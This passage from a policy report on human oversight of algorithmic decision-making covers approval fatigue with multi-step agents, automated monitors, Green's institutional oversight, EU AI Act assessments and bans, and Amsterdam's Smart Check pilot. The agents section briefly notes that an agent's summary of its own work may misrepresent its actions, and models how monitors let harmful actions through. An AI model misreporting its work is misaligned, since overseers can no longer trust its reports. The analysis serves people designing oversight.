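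Only endpoint action and involved interaction let a person change the result in this sense, as well as prevent it. They correspond to the relationships between problems that mathematicians call many-one and Turing reductions, respectively. A person can solve more problems through involved interaction than through endpoint action, partly for practical reasons. For example, a person can answer 20 yes-or-no questions, but nobody could choose from a list of the million or so possible combinations of answers.

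In a simple system, the city can check for a real query by running the same test claim twice, with the reviewer pressing "pay" once and "refer" once. If the claim goes to the investigator both times, the reviewer's choice has no effect. For a complicated program, a few test claims may not be enough, and someone would have to analyse how the program works.

The classification describes what a person could do, but she may do less in practice. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* treats credit scoring in the SCHUFA case as an endpoint action that the courts saw as little more than trivial monitoring, because the score in effect settled the decision. The ranking can also mislead about safety, because a working brake is more useful than a long conversation about the route when a car is about to hit someone. The Uber driver counts as a trivial monitor, but she could have saved a life by braking.

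*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* argues that the law should encourage involved interaction, since each question reveals something about what the system is doing. It acknowledges that after 20 exchanges between the caseworker and the software, it may be very hard to say whose contribution caused a wrongful referral. More exchanges also give her more chances to get tired, and can hide how little influence she has.

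### Agents that take many steps

AI agents make every part of this scheme harder to carry out. Suppose the city uses an agent to handle changes of address. For each claim, it takes 40 steps to read letters, update records, recalculate the benefit and write to the claimant. If each step is correct 99 per cent of the time, independently of the others, about 67 per cent of claims are free of errors (0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 0.67). If the caseworker had to approve every step for 100 claims a day, she would face 4,000 requests, which would take her about 33 hours at 30 seconds each.

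In practice she would start clicking "approve" without reading, which Mitchell and colleagues call approval fatigue. They add that the information she needs is dense and scattered across the system, and may change or disappear before she looks at it. Reading only the final letter to the claimant would not be enough, because it could look fine even if the agent had altered the wrong record. Mitchell and colleagues also cite research in which experienced software developers trusted an agent's plan to match what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. An agent's summary of its own work may also be misleading, so someone has to compare it with the raw record of the agent's actions.

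Testing is also harder with agents, because developers build them to choose their own steps and so can't list everything an agent might do. An agent's abilities can also change when it gets new tools or instructions. *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (PYMNTS, 2026) attributes this point to the final report on AI by the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally. A planted-error test run in March may therefore be a poor guide to the same agent in June.

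Financial regulators have begun to doubt that people can approve everything agents do. In May 2026, Alexander (2026) reported in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* that executives at the Bank of England and the FSB thought it more important to retain overall accountability. In June, Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank, said that relying on a human in the loop for all agent actions was "unlikely to be realistic", according to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns*. The Bank and its partners are considering whether markets need kill switches that could halt trading if AI models fail.

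The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) reports that participants from regulated firms wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limits on what whole systems can do. In the Bank's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), some members of an advisory group said that a kill switch could itself do harm, for example if shutting down one system blocked payments across the financial system.

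The FSB's final guidance, published in October 2026, says that more intensive human oversight will be critical in higher-risk uses. CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* reports that firms should also set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must ask a person for approval. The FSB's position is compatible with Breeden's because, if people can't check every action, firms have to decide which ones people should check.

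This problem has only partly arisen so far. In a Bank of England and Financial Conduct Authority survey from October 2026, 80 per cent of the 105 firms that answered in full had deployed AI agents. Most of these agents supported decisions that people made and carried out, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026).

The city would probably make the best use of the caseworker's attention by having her review each claim once. Mitchell and colleagues suggest letting an agent complete a logical unit of work and then showing all its changes together. The caseworker could see the old and new address and payment, along with the draft letter, on one screen before anything took effect. Under the formal classification, replacing 40 queries with one should make her less powerful, but one decision she understands is better oversight than 40 she approves without scrutiny.

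### Can software watch the software?

One argument for automated monitors is that they don't get tired. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* interprets the FSB's June draft as a move towards automated monitoring, because human review can't keep up at scale. Mitchell and colleagues also support automating checks that need no judgement, and mention "guardian agents" that could watch for signs that a person's oversight is getting worse.

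A monitor can greatly reduce the number of actions people need to check. If an agent takes 10,000 actions a day and a proper check takes two minutes, checking everything would take 333 hours. If 10 of those actions are harmful, a monitor that flags 90 per cent of the harmful actions and 1 per cent of the harmless ones would flag about 109, including nine of the harmful ones. People could check all 109 in under four hours. If they caught 90 per cent of the harmful actions flagged, they would stop about eight a day, whereas one person trying to watch all 10,000 actions would probably stop very few.

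The monitor overcomes the limit on volume, and it can also help with speed if it may block an action by itself. It doesn't help when nobody knows the right answer. It also creates a new limit, because overseers who review only flagged actions can't catch a harmful one that the monitor misses. In this example, the monitor leaves one harmful action a day unflagged, along with 9,890 harmless ones. A person who read 100 of the unflagged actions at random each day would find a harmful one about every 99 days.

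Adding a second monitor might help. If two monitors each miss 10 per cent of harmful actions and their misses are independent, together they miss only 1 per cent. If they miss the same actions, they still miss 10 per cent. Members of the Bank of England's advisory group warned that shared dependencies can make systems fail together even when their AI models differ, so a firm shouldn't assume that monitors from different companies will fail independently.

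People therefore still have to test the monitors. Planted errors work very well for this, since a monitor can process thousands overnight without fatigue, and 299 errors are no harder to arrange than 29. Irreversible actions should also require human approval, and people should regularly compare what the agent reports with what it did. Someone must be able to switch the agent off and know what will happen to claimants when it stops.

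People also have to judge the rules the monitor enforces. Software that checked Robodebt's notices against the income-averaging formula would have approved almost all of them because the arithmetic was usually right, even though the formula was unlawful.

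## What should be assessed before a system is deployed?

The basic mistake in Robodebt was the decision to use income averaging at all. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that governments should examine such decisions before a system goes into use, and that the promise of human oversight gives them an excuse not to. He uses "human oversight" to mean a person's judgement about a single output, as when the caseworker reviews a fraud score. His criticism does not cover a team leader who looks for patterns across a month of claims.

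### Green's case against relying on overseers

Green collected 41 documents that require or recommend human oversight of government algorithms. Of these, 23 were laws or bills and eight were official guidance. The other ten concerned two controversial American tools, the risk scores that criminal courts use and the child-welfare tool in Allegheny County. He found three approaches:

- 20 documents restrict decisions that are "solely" automated, as the GDPR does
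- 14 emphasise that a person keeps discretion over the decision
- 7 require human involvement to be "meaningful"

Green's first objection is that people can't reliably do what these policies expect. Most high-stakes government decisions already involve a person, so a ban on solely automated decisions changes little, and an agency can avoid it by adding a token reviewer. A right to human review afterwards leaves people to seek a correction once the decision has already harmed them. Green finds that policies relying on human discretion do little better. London police officers believed matches from live facial recognition about three times as often as the matches were right, while American judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants. Policies that call for "meaningful" involvement usually mean that overseers can override the system, understand it and weigh other information.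 Green argues that being able to override or understand a system often fails to improve decisions, and that automation bias, which makes it harder to weigh other information, persists even after training.

The second flaw follows from the first. If oversight doesn't work but people believe it does, agencies adopt systems they would otherwise have rejected. Green's main example is a 2016 ruling, *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing, provided that they used their own discretion and saw a list of warnings about the tool. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score can improve sentencing only if it changes some sentences, so a score that isn't allowed to change any is useless. He concludes that an agency should fix a system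 or stop using it if it expects staff to override it often.

Oversight also shifts blame onto lower-ranking staff. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed "a horrible investigation", and the force disciplined the detective and his commanding officer. The chief had said that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Green considers the chief and the vendors, having chosen to use the system, more responsible than the officers.

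The last step of Green's argument is the hardest to answer. Even if overseers caught every error, a system that expanded surveillance or violated people's rights would still do so, and critics would find it harder to oppose because it made no mistakes. Better experimental results for overseers can't refute this part of the argument.

### Institutional oversight in two stages

Green proposes "institutional oversight", in which an agency has to justify a high-stakes system before using it. He doesn't want governments to remove human overseers or give up algorithms.

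In the first stage, the agency writes a report on whether the algorithm should be used in the decision. Some uses are unacceptable however accurate the system is. For other uses, the answer depends on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. An algorithm is trustworthy if rigorous tests have shown that it is accurate and fair at this particular task, and if its code, training data and development are open to examination. Algorithms used in higher-stakes decisions must meet a higher standard of trustworthiness.

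| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only people, with the algorithm where research shows a benefit | Only people |
| More trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only the algorithm | Mainly or only people, with the algorithm where research shows a benefit |

If people will work with the algorithm, the agency also needs evidence that the combination improves decisions and that people can carry out the planned oversight. Green suggests running experiments first with members of the public, which is quick and cheap, and then with practitioners. Without sufficient evidence, the agency should not combine the two. If it goes ahead, it should keep monitoring how staff use the system, since this may change over time.

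In the second stage, the agency publishes the report, and the public or an elected body has to approve it. Green's model for cities is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts. It requires a department that wants surveillance technology to submit a report to the City Council, which discusses the report in public and then approves or rejects the request. American federal agencies could use their existing procedure for new regulations, in which they publish a proposal, take comments and explain how they responded.

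This would be demanding for the hypothetical benefits office. Its caseworkers need little discretion to check whether a claimant's income is below a limit, but much more to decide whether a sick man's two addresses suggest deceit. Even with a well-tested fraud score, the city would have to compare caseworkers who see the score with caseworkers who don't, publish the results and win a vote.

### Replies to Green

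Green wrote in 2022 that the vast majority of research showed people to be unreliable overseers. The evidence since then is more mixed. Radiologists have done well with AI in breast screening, and judges in Dane County made more accurate decisions than they would have by simply following the tool's recommendations. These results are compatible with his proposal, which calls for evidence on each oversight arrangement, and the Swedish screening trial is evidence of that kind. But they weaken his default assumption that oversight will fail, at least where people can check an output quickly.

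Green's proposal also requires an agency to prove that an algorithm improves decisions, but lets it keep an old process that nobody has ever tested. He rightly notes that an agency can reject an algorithm and still reform the old process, but his two stages don't require it to.

A system can also be unjust even if a majority votes for it. Many voters may dislike people who claim benefits, and a council could approve an unfair fraud score by a large majority. Green's list of unacceptable uses would have to cover such cases before the vote, so it matters a lot who writes that list.

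Scantamburlo, Crafa and Grandi cite Green's proposal in *Moral Exercises for Human Oversight of Algorithmic Decision-Making*, but they worry that people will treat ethics as a procedure to complete, and they want to train the judgement of those who build and run a system. In their exercises, a team first agrees on its values, then considers whether its decision in one case could serve as a general rule, and then discusses a case in which following the rule would do harm. They accept that this won't fix the cognitive limits that Green describes. The exercises could improve the report in his first stage but can't replace the evidence in it.

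In the opinion piece *If human oversight fails, how can we build AI systems that don’t?*, Santoro agrees with Green that late intervention is unreliable but disagrees with him about discretion. Santoro argues that if the clues people use are systematic enough to guide them, developers should build those clues into the model. This would work for the man who moved house, since the company could add the date of his move. It would work less well for a claimant whose circumstances nobody had anticipated, which is when discretion matters most.

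### What an accuracy test leaves out

A technical test can show that the city's system finds 40 of 50 fraudulent claims and wrongly flags 80 honest ones. Deciding whether the city should use the system also requires an ethical assessment.

Such an assessment begins with the system's aim. Preventing fraud is legitimate, but the data could also serve other aims. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised Amsterdam on its welfare algorithm, wondered why the city didn't build one to find people who were entitled to benefits but had not applied.

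The next question is whether prediction suits the task. Green thinks machine learning may be appropriate where the whole problem is to predict something, but not where the decision-maker has to balance a prediction against other considerations. The predicted outcome also has to be measurable. Investigators can often establish that a claim was false, but if the training data records only which claims staff found suspicious, the system will learn to predict staff suspicion.

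The assessment should also consider who bears the errors. If the city pays a fraudulent claim, it loses some money, but an honest claimant who waits weeks for a payment may lose a home. Whether the errors are acceptable also depends on how common fraud is. With 50 fraudulent claims in 1,000, the city investigates two honest people for each fraud it finds. If there were only 30, a system with the same hit and false-alarm rates would find 24 frauds and flag about 82 honest people, or more than three for each fraud. Someone could reasonably accept the first ratio and reject the second, though the system would be equally good at telling fraudulent claims from honest ones.

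An assessor also has to compare the system with the alternatives, including some that use no AI. The city might prevent more wrong payments by simplifying the form or by phoning claimants whose papers don't match. The assessor should judge the system against what the city would otherwise do, rather than against a perfect process.

Finally, the assessment should establish whether claimants' representatives, caseworkers or elected councillors can stop the project, and whether anyone consults them before the city signs a contract. This matters because a sick person can't apply to a different benefits office, as a customer who dislikes a bank's methods can try another bank.

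### What Article 27 of the AI Act requires

Article 27 requires some deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk system. According to Springlex's *Article 27 Fundamental rights impact assessment for high-risk AI systems* (2024), the duty applies to public bodies and to private organisations that provide public services. It also applies to any deployer that uses AI to score people's creditworthiness or to assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance. Systems for critical infrastructure are exempt. The city must therefore assess its fraud score. An ordinary private company that uses AI to rank job applicants does not have to carry out an assessment, although hiring is also a high-risk use.

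The assessment has six parts:

- the processes in which the deployer will use the system
- how long and how often it will use it
- which people and groups the system is likely to affect
- the specific risks of harm to them
- how the deployer will implement human oversight
- what it will do if the risks materialise, including its arrangements for governance and complaints

The deployer must send the results to the market surveillance authority (the national regulator for AI products) and update the assessment when something in it changes. In similar cases, the deployer can rely on an earlier assessment or on one carried out by the provider.

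This covers who might be harmed by errors, but Article 27 doesn't expressly require the city to justify its aim, consider alternatives or consult claimants. It requires the city to describe the oversight, but not to show that it works. The city could write that a trained caseworker reviews every high score, which is the kind of assurance Green distrusts.

Article 27 of the EU AI Act doesn't forbid a deployer from using a system that its own assessment finds dangerous, and the regulator doesn't have to approve the assessment first. Other parts of the Act let the regulator investigate a system and demand changes, even if the system complies with the Act, but the regulator would have to take the initiative. The GDPR is stricter. If a data protection impact assessment finds a high risk that the organisation can't reduce, the organisation must consult the data protection authority before it starts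 processing the data, and the authority can ban the processing.

In July 2026 the European Union's Digital Omnibus changed how these two assessments fit together. Under the 2024 wording (reproduced in DATUREX, 2024), the fundamental rights assessment was to "complement" the data protection one where they overlapped. In its fundamental rights assessment, a deployer may now refer to or copy the relevant sections of its data protection assessment, and the EU's AI Office must develop a template that allows this. The list of deployers and the six parts have not changed.

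Civil society groups have had mixed reactions. ECNL's *AI Omnibus* (2026) welcomes the decision to keep the assessment, which some companies wanted to abolish. ECNL had itself recommended cross-references, but the paper points out that organisations don't publish data protection assessments and that in practice these cover fundamental rights incompletely. EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) warns that deployers could use cross-references as a shortcut and consider only risks to data protection. This concern is reasonable, because the city's data protection assessment might describe in detail which records the system reads but include little about what happens to a claimant who can't pay the rent.

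ECNL expects some providers to rush systems onto the market before the high-risk rules apply in December 2027, because the rules won't cover systems already on sale by then unless someone substantially modifies them. The 2024 Act set a separate deadline of August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities, so the city could not rely on that exemption forever.

### Can the procedure end in "no"?

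Governments have other procedures for examining a system in advance, including the provider's conformity assessment under the AI Act. In 2024, a committee of the Council of Europe, the continent's human rights organisation, adopted HUDERIA, a method for assessing risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Dutch Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment, which researchers at Utrecht University developed for the interior ministry, guides a project team through a structured discussion. Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment is a questionnaire that federal departments complete before they automate a decision, and its score places the system on one of four levels.

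| Procedure | Who carries it out | How it can end in "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Conformity assessment | The provider, or an outside body for some systems | The provider may not sell a system that fails |
| Article 27 | The deployer | Only if the deployer decides to stop |
| HUDERIA | Any organisation that adopts the method | An early step considers whether AI is appropriate, but the method is not binding |
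| Dutch assessment | The project team and its advisers | The team can find the interference with rights unnecessary or disproportionate |
| Canadian assessment | The federal department | At the highest level, a committee of ministers can withhold approval |

The conformity assessment has the most power to stop a deployment, but it doesn't address whether a city should score benefits claimants at all. The provider also assesses its own system for most of the uses listed in Annex III, including benefits. For AI in products such as medical devices, the Omnibus confirms that the provider follows the procedure in the law covering that product, and that including AI doesn't by itself require a manufacturer to use an outside assessor.

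HUDERIA and the Dutch assessment come closer to the ethical questions, but each leaves the answers to people who may want the project to go ahead. In Canada, a high score usually adds duties instead of stopping the system. Green notes that one of these duties is to have a person make the final decision when the likely impact is high or very high. A department can therefore respond to a high score by adding the safeguard that he considers least reliable. Among these procedures, only Canada's top level resembles his second stage, and at that level ministers give approval without a public vote.

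### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam examined its welfare-fraud model more thoroughly than most cities would, and the case shows how much an assessment can miss. The city began designing the model, called Smart Check, in 2019. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), it was meant to eventually replace the caseworkers who decide which benefit applications need investigation. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, find a larger share of real errors and save €2.4 million a year.

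The safeguards were extensive. The developers chose a type of model whose reasoning people can inspect, and trained it on 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 facts about an applicant, such as assets and earlier benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project. But in March 2022 the Participation Council, an advisory body of benefit recipients and their advocates, called for the city to stop. It argued that the experiment affected people's fundamental rights and was disproportionate when only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent. The city removed some variables in response, but continued the project.

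It then tested the model on old applications, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom that obtained the code and had the city run further tests, gives these figures for the original model:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
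| Flagged, out of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three measures suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants, and the last suggests bias against Dutch applicants. Amsterdam chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigation evenly. The figures also imply that 47 per cent of the Dutch applications in this data, and 60 per cent of the others, counted as worth investigating. Either non-Dutch applicants had made more mistakes or staff had been quicker to find fault with them, and the model could not distinguish between these explanations.

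To correct the bias, the developers gave less weight to past cases in which people with non-Western nationalities had made serious errors, and more weight to cases in which people with Western nationalities had. This made the rates of wrongful flagging almost equal for the two groups on the old applications.

In 2023 the city tried the corrected model on nearly 1,600 new applications, and the bias reappeared in the opposite direction. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22 per cent more likely to wrongly flag women than men. Lighthouse Reports found that it also led to more investigations and was hardly better than caseworkers at choosing which cases to investigate. Part of the reason may be that more than half of the training cases were worth investigating, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 per cent of applicants. Raising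 the threshold for flagging could have fixed the excess but would not have explained the reversed bias.

The city's own account, on openresearch.amsterdam, is more favorable, reporting that Smart Check appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the analysis of bias was inconclusive. The disagreement about performance is hard to settle because the city ran the journalists' tests for them and could not fully reproduce its own earlier results. The staff's role is also unclear. Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the old screening during the pilot, but according to the Pulitzer Center account, a person reviewed each application at the same time.

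The two accounts may be compatible on bias. Suppose half the applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 40 of 800 men and 49 of 800 women. The rate for women would be 22 per cent higher, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about a third of the time. If the model wrongly flagged several times as many people and the percentage gap stayed the same, it would be much harder to attribute to chance. A pilot of this size could therefore raise a serious suspicion of discrimination without confirming it.

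The project manager wanted to test for about another year. Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023 because the city could not be certain of preventing discrimination, and the city council agreed the following April. Smart Check had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. The city went back to its caseworkers, who were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, according to the city's own analysis.

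### Have assessments changed or stopped projects?

In Amsterdam, the early assessments changed the design but did not stop the project. The Participation Council's criticism led the developers to drop variables such as age, and the first bias test led them to reweight the data. The project ended only after a pilot on real applicants, under an official who was willing to lose the money already spent. The Participation Council had wanted to end it 20 months earlier but had no power to do so. Elisabeth IJmker, a city councillor, complained that the city council learned of the pilot only in the month it was due to start, and that it was "being informed" rather than asked to vote.

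Other Dutch cases are less encouraging. *How Dutch activists got an invasive fraud detection algorithm banned* (Vervloesem, 2020) describes SyRI, a national system that searched linked government databases for unlikely combinations of facts about people. The data protection authority and the Council of State, which advises on legislation, raised major objections. The government used SyRI anyway, until activists sued and won. Rotterdam told the newsroom Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its welfare-fraud model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately. According to *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* (van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes), the city gave up the model in 2023, after Lighthouse Reports had exposed its biases.

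These cases suggest that an objection has more effect when the person who makes it, or a court, can stop the project. They can't show how often assessments work, because the news seldom covers agencies that drop a plan after an early assessment or approve a harmful system that nobody investigates.

### Objections to prior assessment

Organisations usually assess their own projects, and they may avoid awkward questions without meaning to. Amsterdam chose which groups to test for bias, and it didn't test applicants with children. Lighthouse Reports did, and found that the model was more likely to wrongly flag them. Reweighting the data by nationality had widened that gap. To its credit, the city ran the outsiders' tests on its confidential data and returned only totals. The same method could allow outside checks elsewhere without releasing anyone's file.

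Assessment before deployment can also miss effects that appear only in use. Smart Check passed its bias test on old applications and failed on new ones, so a longer assessment form would probably not have helped. But Van Schie and colleagues argue that Rotterdam could have identified the biases in its model before using it, by examining the model's categories in light of the history of Dutch welfare. It would make sense to do such work first, then test on old cases, and then run a small pilot with written conditions for ending it. The pilot has to be large enough to detect the harm in question, which is uncomfortable because the errors affect real people while the city collects its data.

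De Zwart said that Amsterdam had used every tool in the "responsible-AI tool kit", including a human rights assessment, and had still gone ahead with "something that is fundamentally a bad idea". If no finding would stop a project, the assessment only documents it. An assessment is more likely to affect the decision if the organisation has said in advance which findings would end the project. For example, the benefits office could commit to stopping if the system flagged more than two honest people for each fraud, or if caseworkers made at least as many mistakes with the score as without it.

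Finally, delaying a system can also harm people. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, said that stopping it was also a decision to return to a process with its own biases. The harm is easier to see in breast screening. Radiologists with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women in the Swedish trial, so a country that screened 100,000 women a year would miss about 140 cancers at screening if it waited another year. Doctors would find some of these cancers later, and others might never have caused harm.

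Whether an assessment is worth the delay depends on how likely the system is to be harmful and how long the harm would go unnoticed. Suppose a city's new system has an 80 per cent chance of preventing 20 wrongful refusals a month and a 20 per cent chance of causing 30. Waiting six months for a reliable assessment would allow an average of 96 wrongful refusals that the system would have prevented (0.8 × 20 × 6). If the city would otherwise take two years to notice that the system was harmful, the assessment would prevent an average of 144 (0.2 × 30 × 24), so it is worth the delay. If the city would notice within six months, the assessment would prevent an average of at most 36, and a closely watched pilot would be better.

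## Should some systems not be deployed at all?

There are four main grounds for refusing to deploy an AI system. The use may be wrong even if the system is accurate. The system may not do what its seller claims. A prediction about someone's future may be a poor basis for the decision. Or the system may need oversight nobody can provide. Critics often treat these as a single objection, but greater accuracy would resolve some of them and make others worse.

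### Uses that are wrong even if the system is accurate

People might stay away from protests if police could identify everyone there from camera footage, even if the system never made a false match. A more accurate system would give them more to fear. Green calls the limits on such uses "red lines" and gives police facial recognition and predictive policing as examples.

One way to test an objection to deploying a system is to ask whether it would remain if the system never made a mistake. Some people oppose facial recognition because it misidentifies Black people more often than white people. If that were their only reason, they would have to accept a system that identified everyone equally well. Most campaigners would probably still object for another reason. They should state that reason, because a vendor can reduce its system's error rates and claim to have answered them.

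People disagree about which uses are wrong, and no experiment can settle the matter. A city could use the same cameras to monitor protesters or to help find an abducted child, so a ban usually has to cover a purpose rather than a technology. But once a city has installed cameras for rare emergencies, it can use them on protesters just by changing its rules.

### Systems that don't work

*The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) argues that scholars and lawmakers debate the ethics of AI systems before anyone has shown that the systems work. A product that doesn't work offers little benefit to weigh against its harms.

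Raji and colleagues examined 283 reported cases from 2012 to 2021 in which an AI failure had caused harm. They sorted the failures into impossible tasks, engineering mistakes, problems that appear after deployment, and false or exaggerated claims. In Michigan, a system called MIDAS falsely flagged more than 20,000 unemployment benefit claims as fraud. One claimant, Brian Russell, had to file for bankruptcy, and the state took two years to clear him. New York's transit authority went ahead with facial recognition after a pilot with a reported error rate of 100 per cent.

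Permanently refusing to deploy a system is justified only when its task is impossible. Software that claims to recognise criminals by their faces, for example, won't improve with more data, because there is no plausible link between a face and a crime. If the problem is an engineering mistake, refusal is justified only until someone has fixed the system and tested it again. Raji and colleagues admit that claims of impossibility sometimes rest on contested philosophical grounds, so opponents of a system will usually do better with evidence that the particular product fails.

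That evidence is often missing because auditors check something else. According to Raji and colleagues, audits of AI hiring tools focus on whether the tool selects protected groups at no less than 80 per cent of the rate for others, and rarely on whether it identifies good workers. A tool that chose applicants at random would usually pass such an audit if there were enough of them.

The 283 cases show that an agency shouldn't assume a product works just because someone is selling it. They come from a database of incidents and controversies, so they can't be used to estimate how common failure is.

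### Predicting a person's future

Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, object to a whole class of systems. They use "predictive optimization" for machine learning that predicts a future outcome for an individual, where an organisation then bases a decision about that person on the prediction. From 387 articles, reports and web pages they compiled 47 possible examples, and they studied eight in detail. They make seven objections:

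| Objection | Example |
|---|---|
| A good prediction may not lead to a good decision | A student may be likely to drop out because she is moving to another city, so extra help won't keep her |
| Developers predict what they can measure | A health tool predicted the cost of patients' care as a stand-in for their medical need |
| The training data come from somewhere else | In some US courts, violent reoffending was less than a tenth as common as in a bail tool's training data |
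| People's lives are hard to predict | People with little or no expertise in criminal justice predicted reoffending as accurately as COMPAS |
| Technical fixes can't remove unfairness between groups | If two groups reoffend at different rates, a calibrated score can't give both the same rate of false alarms |
| Proper appeals use up the savings | None of the eight systems seemed to let people contest decisions adequately |
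| People adapt to the score | A proposed score for allocating kidneys would have favoured patients whose kidneys failed when they were younger |

The first objection stands out because it would apply even to perfect predictions. A court may correctly predict that a defendant will miss his hearing, but this doesn't show that jail is the best response. It might be cheaper and fairer to help him get there. A prediction can also change what happens. Wang and colleagues cite research in which higher bail increased reoffending, so setting bail by predicted risk could help make the predictions come true.

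Wang and colleagues conclude that such systems are "presumptively illegitimate", meaning that nobody should use one until its developer has answered the objections. Their evidence is uneven. For Velogica, a life-insurance tool, they found only partial or circumstantial support for each of the seven objections. They also chose and judged the eight cases themselves. The study is better evidence that these problems recur than that any one of them is reason enough not to deploy a system. Several also apply to human decisions, since a judge who sets bail by intuition is predicting what the defendant will do.

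Under this definition, the argument mostly doesn't apply to the invented benefits office, because its system estimates whether a claim is fraudulent now, not what the claimant will do in the future. An investigator can often find out whether the claim is fraudulent. The argument would apply if the city scored people on how likely they were to cheat next year and restricted their benefits today. An investigator couldn't clear an honest claimant then, because there would be nothing yet to investigate.

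### Oversight that nobody can provide

If nobody can oversee a system, that is a reason not to deploy it only when the system needs oversight to be acceptable. A spam filter can work unsupervised because its mistakes do little harm. The difficult cases are systems whose errors do serious harm and that operate in conditions, such as extreme speed or volume, where a person can't catch those errors. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the power to do so.

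An organisation in this position should deploy the system only if it would still do so assuming that its overseer will catch nothing. Ineffective oversight is often the easiest reason for refusal to remove, because the organisation can slow the system down or give it a smaller task. An agent that nobody can safely supervise while it changes benefit payments might be acceptable if it only drafts letters.

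Once Article 14 of the AI Act applies, a provider could not lawfully sell a high-risk system that nobody can oversee effectively, even though the Act doesn't list such systems among its bans. Much will depend on how regulators interpret "effectively".

### What the AI Act bans

Article 5 of the AI Act contains its outright bans. Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices* explains that they have applied since 2 February 2025 and that each system needs a case-by-case assessment. They cover:

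- manipulating or deceiving people in ways that distort their behaviour and cause significant harm
- exploiting people's age, disability or social or economic situation with the same effect
- social scoring that leads to unjustified treatment, or to bad treatment in an unrelated part of life
- predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits
- building facial recognition databases by collecting images indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras
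- inferring emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons
- using biometric data to infer such things as race, political opinions, religion or sexual orientation
- identifying people at a distance in public places in real time for law enforcement, with exceptions

From 2 December 2026, the Act will also ban systems that generate realistic intimate material of an identifiable person without that person's consent, and systems that generate child sexual abuse material (Lewis Silkin, *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light*, 2026). *Chapter II*, a guide to the Act's prohibitions, puts the maximum fine for a breach at €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover.

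Most of these uses would be wrong even if the systems worked perfectly. The ban on inferring emotions also reflects doubts about whether the technology works. That makes its exception for safety uses puzzling, because using a system for safety doesn't make it more accurate. The ban on live identification still lets police use it to search for certain victims, prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or find suspects in listed serious crimes, usually with prior approval from a court or an independent authority.

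The two new bans depend partly on a provider's safeguards. According to the recitals of the European Union's amending regulation, a provider may not sell a system intended to produce the prohibited material. It also may not sell a general image generator from which people can foreseeably and repeatedly get such material, unless the provider has reasonable and adequate safeguards, such as filters. Two companies could therefore sell almost the same model, but only the one with such safeguards would be doing so lawfully. A deployer breaks the bans only by using a system for the prohibited purpose, not by producing such an image by accident.

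Governments disagreed about adding bans in the middle of other reforms. In comments collected by the Council of the EU, Ireland supported a ban on these systems, while Finland objected that new prohibitions made the law less predictable and could delay the other amendments. EDRi thought the harms were real but the process rushed, since Article 112 of the Act already had a procedure for reviewing the list. It also objected that companies can still export systems that the EU prohibits at home. Another large gap is that the Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, as the text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

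### When a person's role decides whether a system is banned

The ban on predicting crime exempts systems that support a human assessment of whether someone was involved in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to the crime. This exemption is unusual because it makes a system's legality depend partly on the role of the person making the assessment.

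Suppose a police system ranks residents by age, address and family background, and an officer reviews the top 100 names before anyone visits them. The officer's review doesn't exempt the system from the EU AI Act's ban on predicting crime based solely on profiling. "Solely" in that ban refers to what the prediction is based on, whereas in Article 22 of the GDPR it refers to a decision made without real human involvement. A detective who has fingerprints linking a man to a burglary could probably still lawfully use software to look for links between him and similar burglaries, because she had a factual reason to suspect him before she used it.

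Most oversight rules ask a person to check a system's output, whereas this exemption requires the person to have her own grounds before the system is used. It also reflects a principle separate from accuracy, that the state should judge people by what they have done and not by whom they resemble.

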